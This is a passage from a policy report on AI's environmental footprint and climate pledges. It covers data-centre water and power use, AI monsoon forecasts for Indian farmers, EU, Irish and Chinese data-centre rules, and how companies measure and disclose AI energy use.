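Aczel warned in the release that judging AI by carbon alone might lead people to think renewables make it clean, even though renewables can create other problems. In her report's most striking example, switching from coal to bioenergy on average cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by 70% but increases its water footprint more than thirty-fold. This is a good argument against powering data centres with crops, but a weak one against Stiell's call for renewables in general, since wind turbines and solar panels need hardly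 any water to run, though they need land.

### Projects that residents have stopped

Electricity bills and water use are two of the main reasons people give for opposing data centres, and some opponents have succeeded. In September 2025 Google withdrew its application for a large site in Indianapolis shortly before the city council was due to vote on it. Opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $98 billion of American projects in one quarter of 2025, but that figure is harder to interpret because a delayed project may still go ahead and a blocked one may be proposed again in a neighbouring county.

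That happened near Tucson, Arizona, where the city council voted unanimously in August 2025 against a large development called Project Blue after residents objected to the water and power it would use in the desert. The developer carried on outside the city with a new design that relied on air cooling. This answered much of the objection about water, but air cooling generally needs more electricity, which residents had also objected to.

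## Whether developing countries share the benefits

Stiell asked who gets the benefits of AI, and wanted affordable tools that would help farmers in poorer countries prepare for drought and give families earlier flood warnings. India already has a farming tool similar to what he described. In 2025 its government texted 38 million farmers monsoon forecasts from AI models that need very little computing.

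### What a country needs to use AI

The IEA's 2025 study found that emerging and developing economies other than China had half of the world's internet users but less than 10% of its data centre capacity, or less than a ninth as much capacity per user as the rest of the world. The gap is probably wider for AI-focused data centres, because their chips are so expensive.

People can use a data centre in another country, so its location does not fully determine who has access. A student in Nairobi can open the same chatbot as a student in Boston, but she needs a reliable connection and may have to pay a price set for American incomes. A Kenyan laboratory that wants to train its own model will probably have to rent foreign chips and pay in foreign currency.

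The World Bank thinks most developing countries should not try to catch up with the leading AI developers. Advanced AI depends on semiconductors, data centres, suitable training data and top researchers. Polity's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the bank's flagship study, describes these as out of reach for most developing countries in the near term. Developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers to reap [AI's] benefits," said Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026).

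But the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) also says that countries must adapt imported AI tools to local languages, institutions and data. For example, most of the AI weather models tested for India in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) had learned about rainfall from a global dataset. Compared with India's own rain gauges, that dataset is too dry in the north-west and too wet in the south-east. Local measurements are therefore needed to judge how far to trust the models.

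The World Bank's largest claim is that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) makes this conditional on governments quickly closing gaps in power, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions. That condition is very demanding, and a government that could meet it would speed up its country's development even without AI.

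### How the monsoon forecasts work

Much of India's farming depends on one rainy season of about four months. A farmer who plants at the first heavy rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows, but waiting too long loses part of the season. The official long-range forecast predicts the date the monsoon will reach Kerala, at India's southern tip. According to *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026), that date is a poor guide to when the rains will start elsewhere.

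Conventional weather models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on powerful computers, which many poor countries lack. Masiwal and colleagues report that in some cases, a forecast for tomorrow in a low-income country is less accurate than a forecast for next week in a rich one. An AI weather model instead learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere usually changes over the next few hours, and repeats that step to forecast further ahead. Training the model is expensive, but running it takes a tiny fraction of the computing that a conventional model needs, and several developers let anyone use their models.

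Masiwal and colleagues compared six AI models and one conventional model on past monsoons. In central India, most of them predicted the start of the rains about two days more accurately than the historical average date did, at up to 15 days' notice. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than the average. The team chose NeuralGCM, from Google, and AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Although the project was well funded, the team left out GenCast, another Google model with good results, partly because it took about 100 times as much computing to run as the other AI models.

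The two models were not good enough alone. Aitken and colleagues argue that a forecast should improve on what farmers can already work out for themselves, so they built a statistical model of an attentive farmer's expectations. It starts with the dates the rains began in 124 years of rain-gauge records. Each week that passes without the rains starting makes them more likely to start in each of the remaining weeks. In one region, the historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If they have not started by 26 June, the chance rises to 42%.

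More than a week ahead, the AI models were not reliably more accurate than this simple calculation. The team therefore combined the two, using past years to estimate how much weight to give each AI forecast at each lead time. The combined forecast gave the probability that the rains would start in each of the next four weeks, for areas roughly 200 km across.

The forecasts gave probabilities because some farmers can take more risk than others. With a 30% chance of a false start, a farmer with irrigation or a second income might plant, while one whose family depends on the crop might wait. Farmers told only "no rain expected" would not have the information to make that choice.

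### How accurate the forecasts were

Aitken and colleagues judged the forecasts partly by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the rains started that week and 0 if they did not. A lower score is better. If the rains start in the week after 26 June, the 9% forecast scores 0.83 and the 42% forecast scores 0.34.

| Period and range | Compared with | Improvement in Brier score |
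|---|---|---|
| 2000–2024, one week ahead | Historical dates | about 25% |
| 2000–2024, one week ahead | An attentive farmer's expectations | about 15% |
| 2000–2024, up to four weeks ahead | Historical dates | 5–10% |
| 2025 season | Historical dates | about 20% |

The attentive farmer is the fairest comparison. Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that the 2000–2024 results may slightly overstate the AI models' accuracy, because the models had trained on many of those years and the team picked the version that performed best. The 2025 result is less open to this bias, since the team publicly archived each forecast when it made it. But it covers only one season, an odd one in which historical dates were an unusually poor guide, while the forecasts were about as accurate as in a normal year.

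That season, the monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled on 29 May for more than two weeks. Farmers farther north who planted because of the early arrival could have lost their seed. Both AI models had predicted from data for 20 May that the rain would come early and then pause for a long time, and the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent weekly updates to farmers in 13 states.

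### What farmers gained

The two papers measure how accurate the forecasts were, but not what the 38 million recipients did with them. The number of texts sent also does not show how many people read or trusted them.

The evidence on farmers' behaviour comes from earlier work. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes a study in which researchers shared a localised forecast with about 250 Indian villages. Farmers there used to hear when the monsoon had reached India's southern tip and then often waited for it to reach them, by which time it could be too late to change crops or plant more land. The University of Chicago says an experiment in Telangana found substantial savings and averted losses among farmers who received a forecast a month ahead. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and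 relevant weather forecasts* summarises a study in which farmers planted less land when they learned the season would be shorter than they had expected.

*How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that the World Bank credits an AI forecasting system with saving small farmers in Telangana up to $560 each. The figure may come from the earlier experiment there, in which case it is better evidence for early local forecasts than for AI in particular. It is also a maximum, so multiplying it by 38 million farmers would overstate the total savings.

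Michael Kremer, a University of Chicago economist who worked on both papers, says in Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* that the forecasts likely generate more than $100 for farmers per dollar the government invests. If the service cost 10 cents per farmer each season, the average farmer would have to gain more than $10 for this to be true. A gain of that size is believable for a family deciding when to plant a whole crop, but the estimate comes from one of the people who designed the service.

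Aitken and colleagues warn against judging forecasts by one season's profits. A cautious farmer might respond to a risk of drought by buying hardier seed that yields less in a good year. If the drought does not come, the farmer earns less, even though buying the seed was sensible. Aitken and colleagues would instead test whether farmers who receive forecasts make different decisions from those who do not. This is a sound test of whether forecasts matter to people, but a finance ministry will also want to know how they affect incomes, which several seasons of data could show.

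### The second season

India expanded the service in 2026 and did more of the work itself. On 11 May the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-based system, which covers 3,196 blocks, or sub-districts, in 15 states and one union territory. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that the system issues probabilistic forecasts every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. A separate pilot in Uttar Pradesh forecasts rainfall on a one-kilometre grid.

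The department and two other Indian public institutes developed the new model, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*. In 2025, India relied on models from Google and a European agency, combined using a method devised mainly at American universities. Local development matters as much as the number of farmers the model reaches, because a country that can build and check its own system is less exposed if a foreign company or donor loses interest.

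Telangana now sends the forecasts by WhatsApp as local-language text, voice notes and images. Voice notes help farmers who cannot read, but only if someone in the family has a smartphone.

The weather department expected the 2026 monsoon to reach Kerala by 26 May, five days early, but it came late, and the rains in June were erratic. *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) argues that weak local advice and limited irrigation left small farmers with less time to sow, and threatened pulses, oilseeds and coarse cereals. It calls for climate tools that work for individual fields. The missed date was for Kerala, so it does not show that the new local forecasts failed. But even with an accurate forecast of a dry month, farmers would still need irrigation to water their crops.

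### What AI forecasts still depend on

India could check the AI models against rainfall records dating back to 1901 from a fixed network of 1,380 stations. Many African countries have far fewer gauges and shorter records. Aitken and colleagues found that with less history, the statistical part of their system got worse but the combined forecast hardly did. Countries with sparse records could therefore use the method, but they would still need gauges to check its forecasts.

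An AI weather model also needs to start from an accurate picture of the current atmosphere. In 2025 that picture came from American and European public agencies, which combine observations from satellites, weather balloons, ships and ground stations. If governments cut these services because AI forecasts are cheap, the forecasts will get worse.

Flood warning has similar limits. Google runs an AI system that forecasts river floods in more than 80 countries. It learns from gauged rivers how rainfall and terrain affect flow, and applies this to rivers without gauges. Its researchers reported in 2024 that its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as same-day estimates from the leading global system, run by the European Union's Copernicus programme. Five days is long enough to move people and livestock, but a forecast helps only if a local authority passes it on,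 people believe it and they have somewhere safe to go.

An AI sub-group of Early Warnings for All, the UN initiative to protect everyone with warning systems, works on that gap between the forecast and the warning. The ITU coordinates the sub-group, which looks for weak points in countries' systems where AI might help and then for suitable tools (ITU, 2025). In November 2025 it was still developing a catalogue of these tools. South Korea has funded a project to match countries with tools and run pilots, due to start in January 2026.

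### What the UN programmes offer

The AI for Climate Action initiative is the UNFCCC's main programme for using AI in developing countries. Two bodies of the Technology Mechanism carry it out. The Technology Executive Committee advises governments on policy, and the Climate Technology Centre and Network helps countries that ask for technical support. Lyimo of Tanzania won the award for CLIMAID under this initiative. A prize can draw attention to a good tool, but the tool also needs staff, data and an agency that will keep using it.

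The ITU, UNESCO and Anatel, Brazil's telecommunications regulator, launched the AI Climate Institute at COP30 in November 2025 to train people in developing countries to design and adapt AI for climate work. Its pilot was a five-day workshop in Belém the month before, for 25 students from the eight Amazonian countries. ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology institute, organised the workshop with the non-profit Climate Change AI and a local science park.

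That is a tiny start for a programme meant to serve the whole developing world. According to the launch programme, ITU's *COP30 Announcement* (2025), the founders drew up a plan for 2026 and 2027 and proposed an open online library of teaching material. But the scale of the institute's work was "contingent on securing sufficient resources" (ITU, 2025), and the founders were still looking for funders and partners. Anatel did agree to host the secretariat.

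The ITU's AI Skills Coalition is more ambitious. It aimed to train 10,000 people worldwide in 2025, with an emphasis on developing countries. Reaching that target would be worthwhile, but the number of people who take a course is a weak measure of benefit. A more useful measure would be how many trainees were running a working system two years later.

### Whether the pledge has brought new money

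The Antalya pledge's fourth action promises finance and computing for developing countries without naming a sum. The preamble to the COP31 Presidency's text recalls the Technology Mechanism's initiative but gives it no funds. UN News reported the number of endorsements and commitments at the launch, not amounts of money. Neither the text nor those figures show that the pledge has brought new funding.

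South Korea has signed the pledge, so its support for early warnings could easily appear as progress at the COP32 stocktake. But it had agreed to fund that work by November 2025, a year before the pledge's launch. To show that the fourth action has raised new money, signatories would need to name each contribution, its recipient and the date they approved it.

Even modest sums could help, because a weather service that uses an open AI model needs trained staff and a small computer more than it needs a data centre. Lack of money was a wider complaint at the summit. Stiell called for better access to finance so that developing countries could act on their climate pledges, Eco-Business reported.

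### Data centres as an industry

Many governments, including Türkiye's, want data centres anyway, for investment, tax revenue and control over their own data. India has attracted one of the largest projects. In October 2025 Google announced that it would invest $15 billion over five years in an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast.

Their case has some merit. Countries that only rent computing from abroad pay for it indefinitely and can lose access when a supplier or its government changes the rules. A large data centre that pays its bills can also help a struggling power company finance new plants and lines. As in the United States, other customers gain if the data centre pays more than it adds to the system's costs.

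However, much of the money leaves the host country. A 100 MW AI data centre would cost $4 billion to $5 billion at the IEA's prices, and most of that would buy computers that few countries make. If the data centre ran at full power all year and paid an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the local power company would receive about $70 million. Construction brings jobs for a few years, but a finished data centre needs few staff for its size. The profits from the AI models go to their owners, usually companies based in the United States or China.

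The same data centre would use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, enough for about 1.75 million households using 500 kilowatt-hours each. In a country with regular power cuts, the grid operator might have to choose between supplying the data centre and supplying households, or the owner might burn diesel or gas on site. Data centres and households can also compete for water, as in drought-stricken Querétaro in Mexico. A rich country can usually build the infrastructure to relieve such shortages faster than a poor one.

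A data centre that mainly serves foreign customers may therefore do little for local farmers or flood victims, even if it improves the national accounts. Before granting permits, governments can require developers to pay for new clean power, publish their water use and reserve some computing time for local universities and weather services at a low price. Reserving computing time would put into practice the "equitable access to computing capacity" in the pledge's fourth action. But a small country that makes these demands alone may lose the project to a neighbour that does not.

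## Whether voluntary pledges change what companies do

A small country that fears losing a data centre to its neighbour would be in a stronger position if both governments made the same demands of developers. A voluntary pledge can help, because governments can agree on one within months. It can also set a common way to measure energy use, and give customers and shareholders a public promise to hold companies to. Sometimes it makes a later law easier to pass, since companies have already shown they can do what the law would require.

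But if a pledge's terms are vague, every signatory can claim success. The biggest emitters can stay out, and companies that join may face no checks. A minister under pressure to regulate can cite the pledge as a reason to wait. The Antalya pledge is vulnerable to all of these problems because its terms are vague, the largest American companies have not signed it, and it provides only for a collective review.

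### The COP29 declaration

The closest precedent is the COP29 Declaration on Green Digital Action, which Azerbaijan presented as host of the 2024 summit in Baku, exactly two years before the Antalya launch. By the end of the summit, 75 countries and more than 1,170 companies and other organisations had endorsed it, according to ITU's *Countries and organizations step up Green Digital Action after COP29*. But the list attached to the declaration (COP29, 2024) names 76 states, including China, Japan, Brazil and South Korea but not the United States or India.

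The endorsers affirmed eight objectives, most of them about what digital technology can do for others, such as early warnings and digital skills in poorer countries. One objective deals with the sector's own footprint, covering clean power, supply-chain emissions and measurement. It aims to "contribute to achieving net-zero emissions" but has no date, baseline or amount. The endorsers intended to meet "when necessary", so the Antalya pledge's yearly stocktake is an improvement.

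Support was much broader in Baku, however. The declaration had over 1,000 endorsements on launch day, according to ITU's *COP29 Digitalisation Day ‘hardwires’ the digital technology sector for climate action* (2024), compared with 90 in Antalya. China endorsed the 2024 text but did not sign the AI pledge. One likely reason for the difference is that the declaration covered digital technology in general and asked for almost nothing specific, while governments now compete for AI data centres. A long list of signatures may mainly show that a text asks little of its signatories. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports that 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of the 2026 AI summit, which refers only to voluntary principles on efficient AI.

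In Baku the ITU said it was working on a public database of technology companies' emissions. ITU's *Build an evidence base on the environmental impacts of digital technologies* lists a dashboard launched at the summit, a pilot of the database method in 2025 and a framework of national emissions indicators in 2026. The agency still describes the database as a future project. The ITU also started a two-year project with South Korea's science ministry to train regulators in the Philippines and Tanzania. This work is useful, but the ITU had begun its emissions programme at COP28 in 2023, so the declaration at most contributed to it.

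Emissions from the 200 digital companies tracked by the ITU and the World Benchmarking Alliance rose by 1.4% in 2023 to 297 million tonnes, according to Axon Partners Group's *How digital companies can turn climate promises into measurable action*. This total covers the companies' own operations and purchased electricity. The next edition of the two organisations' report, which uses 2024 data, puts the total at 301 million tonnes, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Digital companies emit 301m tonnes of carbon as AI drives energy surge*. Readers cannot judge the declaration's effect from the 2024 figure, because the declaration came only six weeks before the end of that year.

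Google took part in the COP29 talks in Baku, according to TM Forum's *Telcos in spotlight as COP29 tackles tech’s climate impact*, but its company report shows that its total emissions rose by 18% in 2025. They might have risen even faster without the COP29 declaration, but the ITU's list of results includes no company that changed its plans because of it. The ITU now says the sector's environmental impact is worsening, and calls outside verification and regulation "essential" for accurate and transparent reporting.

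### Two pledges with numbers

European cloud companies and data centre operators founded the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact in January 2021, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined. The pact is voluntary, but it has the figures and dates that the Antalya pledge lacks. Signatories promised to cover 75% of their electricity use with renewable or hourly carbon-free power by the end of 2025, and 100% by the end of 2030. New data centres running at full capacity had to reach a PUE of 1.3 in cool climates and 1.4 in warm ones by 2025. The pact also limits new sites in areas short of water to 0.4 litres of water per kilowatt-hour.

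The 2025 power target was probably too easy. In the first reports to the European Commission, covering 2023, renewables already supplied 87% of the energy used by the European data centres that reported, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Those sites were not exactly the pact's members, and operators with poor results may not have reported. Operators could also count annual certificates as renewable energy. Even so, a target that much of an industry already claims to meet is unlikely to change what it builds.

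The pact may matter more as groundwork for law. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) describes minimum standards for data centres on which the Commission is consulting. They would include a PUE below 1.3 by design for new sites and, by 2030, 100% renewable energy and at most 0.4 cubic metres of water per megawatt-hour. The water limit is the same as the pact's, in different units. The overlap doesn't prove the Commission copied the pact, but companies that promised to meet the limit will find it hard to call it unworkable.

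The Global Methane Pledge, launched at COP26 in 2021, aims to cut methane emissions from human activity by 30% between 2020 and 2030. More than 150 countries have joined, but the target is collective and no country has its own. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme reported that emissions were still rising, and that under existing laws they would be about 5% above the 2020 level in 2030. If countries carried out every plan they had submitted, emissions would fall by 8%, just over a quarter of the promised cut.

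Outsiders can check on methane because satellites can see large leaks. Governments and companies responded to about 12% of the UN programme's leak alerts in its 2025 count, up from 1% a year earlier, so checking seems to have had some effect. The EU's 2024 methane regulation also drew on a reporting method that oil and gas companies had developed voluntarily with the programme. Satellites cannot measure a data centre's electricity use, so checking an AI pledge depends much more on what companies choose to disclose.

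### The EU's reporting law

EU law makes annual reporting mandatory for data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of installed computing power. This threshold is low, since a 100-megawatt site is 200 times that size. EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide by the European Data Centre Association, gives the deadline as 15 May and lists data on energy, sustainability, computing equipment and data traffic. The reports include power usage effectiveness (PUE), water use, reuse of waste heat and the renewable share of energy.

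By both available accounts, at least half of the operators that should have reported did not. According to IIR, about 770 data centres took part in the first round, or roughly 36% of those eligible. Mereu instead gives 770 as the number required to report, and cites an unnamed Commission official who says only half did so in 2026. The 36% figure is probably more reliable for the first round because it comes from a published Commission report.

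National governments have to enforce the duty, and some were slow to prepare. In April 2025, seven months after the first deadline, the Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* (2025) described the directive's article on data centres as still being written into Irish law. Operators already had to report under a separate EU regulation, but until a government is ready to penalise operators that fail to report, a legal duty is not much stronger than a pledge.

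The public also sees very little of what operators submit. The Commission keeps individual reports confidential, although the Netherlands has published all its 2024 forms, according to Uptime Institute (2026). Operators fear that other countries will follow. The Dutch example makes it harder to argue that governments cannot publish such data. Outsiders have even less information about planned sites. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *Revealed*, used estimates of energy, water and emissions when they reported on thousands of European projects in December.

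On 21 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a label that would rate each data centre from A to G. It had postponed the label in June during a dispute over how to treat nuclear power, according to Techzine's *EU data center sustainability label delayed over nuclear controversy*. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the Commission expects the first labels in 2027 and a review by the end of 2028.

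The European Commission's March draft of *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) based a data centre's energy efficiency class on its PUE, with an A for 1.15 or below and a G for anything above 1.9. PUE measures only overheads, so an operator that doubled its computing and electricity use could keep its A. The September proposal also covers clean energy, water, waste heat and flexibility, but Mereu points out that operators could still use annual certificates to offset coal or gas power they use at night.

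The minimum standards would be stricter, because a site that failed them would be breaking the law. According to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), the consultation ends on 14 December and the Commission plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it, so the standards are unlikely to bind anyone by COP32. The supporting study is due to run until early 2028, after the planned date of the proposal.

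Industry groups want the EU to go more slowly. DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) calls performance standards premature and warns that they could distort the market and hold back Europe's digital goals. The association supports a phased approach based on evidence. That evidence is thin, partly because so many operators have not filed their reports.

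The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. A leaked draft shows it is preparing a voluntary agreement to speed up construction without new compulsory green commitments, according to Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026). If such an agreement became a reason to weaken or postpone the minimum standards, it would be a clear case of a voluntary deal delaying regulation, but that has not happened yet. The reporting law is a small burden for operators, so it has probably not driven many projects abroad.

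### Connection rules in Ireland and green power in China

Ireland and China apply their rules before a data centre opens. In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, decided that large new data centres must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their full demand. They must also cover at least 80% of their annual electricity use with additional renewable power from Ireland, after a transition of up to six years. To meet the 80% requirement, a 100 MW data centre running constantly would need about 700,000 megawatt-hours of renewable power a year, about the output of 270 MW of onshore wind turbines running at an average of 30% of capacity.

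This policy is easier to enforce than a reporting duty because a developer that does not meet the terms can be refused a grid connection. It also meets the additionality test that the Antalya pledge omits. But the on-site plant may burn gas, and the renewable share is measured over a year, so a data centre could run on gas during a windless week and still comply. The policy is too new to have measurable results.

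The earlier restrictions around Dublin show how slowly connection rules work. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that data centres' share of metered electricity rose from 21% in 2023 to 22% in 2024, because restrictions on new connections do not stop existing sites from using more of the capacity they already have. Some developers also sought gas network connections to generate their own power.

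Opponents of strict rules say the rules just move projects elsewhere. In August 2024 South Dublin County Council refused Google permission for another data centre, citing a lack of grid capacity and on-site renewable power. Google has kept building in other countries, but nobody can say whether any of those sites replaced the one in Dublin. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know where developers would have built without the rules, and companies rarely publish the sites they considered.

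China's plan includes moving data centres, and several of its national computing hubs are in inland regions with plenty of wind and sun, such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. In July 2024 the government set a target for new data centres in the hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources by the end of 2025. Officials review the energy plans of large projects before construction and can refuse those that fall short.

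However, companies can meet the requirement largely with green power certificates, so a data centre may comply even if coal plants supply it at night. The 80% figure also applies only to the hubs, which could encourage some developers to build outside them. Little information about individual sites is public, so it is unclear how many comply or how much coal the policy has displaced. Still, a large country can steer projects towards its own clean power without losing them, an option Ireland does not have.

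### What the ITU's guideline counts

Pledges and laws both need an agreed way to measure AI's footprint. The ITU published its measurement guideline, L.1801, in February 2026 and offers it to support the Antalya pledge. *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, has equivalent technical content. Both use life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's effects from mining to disposal.

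| Stage | What it includes | Who is likely to hold the data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Mining and processing materials for chips and servers | Suppliers, public databases |
| Production | Making the hardware; designing, testing and first training the model | Hardware makers, the AI developer |
| Use | Answering queries, further training, cooling, storing and sending data | The developer, its cloud provider |
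| End of life | Disposing of hardware; deleting or archiving data | Data centre operators, recyclers |

The guideline requires analysts to report the energy for training separately from the energy for inference, and to specify exactly what the system delivers. For a chatbot, this could be a given number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes, with separate counts for the question, the answer and the "thinking" in between. That would stop a company from comparing its one-line answers with a competitor's long chains of reasoning. Analysts must report climate impact but can choose whether to include water, so a company could follow the guideline without publishing its water use.

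The developer then has to divide the training emissions among the model's uses. Suppose training emits 10,000 tonnes of CO2. If the developer expects 10 billion queries over the model's life, training adds 1 gram to each. If it expects 100 billion, training adds 0.1 grams. The guideline recommends using estimated query volumes, but outsiders cannot check the estimate because only the developer has it.

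The guideline also recommends market-based emissions figures over averages for the local grid. When Meta published its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, it estimated that training had caused 11,390 tonnes of emissions by the local-grid method and zero by the market-based one. Reporting both figures, as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol requires of companies, would be much more informative.

L.1801 does not cover national or global totals, according to ITU's *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026). A company could therefore report falling emissions per query every year while its total emissions doubled. Use of L.1801 is also voluntary. The same document lists Nokia, Orange, ZTE and the French regulator ARCEP among the members that supported L.1801's development, but none of the large American AI developers.

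### What companies publish

The best-known company figures are too different to compare. Google estimated that a median Gemini text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emits 0.03 grams of CO2-equivalent. These estimates exclude training, images and video, and the emissions figure reflects Google's clean power contracts. At the average carbon intensity of data centres' electricity, the same prompt would emit about 0.10 grams. In a blog post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average query but did not explain what counted as one.

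The French developer Mistral came closer to a full life-cycle assessment in July 2025. It estimated that training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months had emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. It put the emissions from a 400-token answer, about a page of text, at 1.14 grams. That is 38 times Google's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the companies measured different tasks and counted emissions differently.

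A median can also hide the heaviest use. If 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one agent task uses 50, the median is still 0.24, but the average is 0.74, three times as much. Even an accurate average would give the total only if the company also published how many queries it handled. Only the companies know that number, how much electricity failed training runs used, and how busy their chips are. Without such data, researchers have to estimate, and ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025) found that estimates of AI's energy use widely rely on indirect methods.

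### How to judge the pledge at COP32

The companies' annual reports available at COP32 will cover 2026 at the latest, and the pledge existed for only six weeks of that year. They can provide a baseline, but the first real evidence on emissions will come in 2028. At COP32, the following indicators would show whether the endorsers had started to act:

- The share of the world's data-centre electricity that endorsers use. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta used about a quarter of it in 2024, so coverage will remain low if they stay out.
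- The number of endorsers with data centres that publish each site's electricity and water use.
- Those endorsers' total emissions in tonnes, on both the local-grid and market-based methods.
- The new clean capacity they have contracted, their hourly match, and any gas plants they have built on site.
- The number of governments that ticked the box on low-emission power and have since proposed a law, and the number that promised an emissions inventory and have published it.
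- Money for developing countries that donors approved after the launch.
- The change in endorsers' emissions and disclosure compared with similar companies that did not sign. This comparison will mean little unless more big technology companies join.
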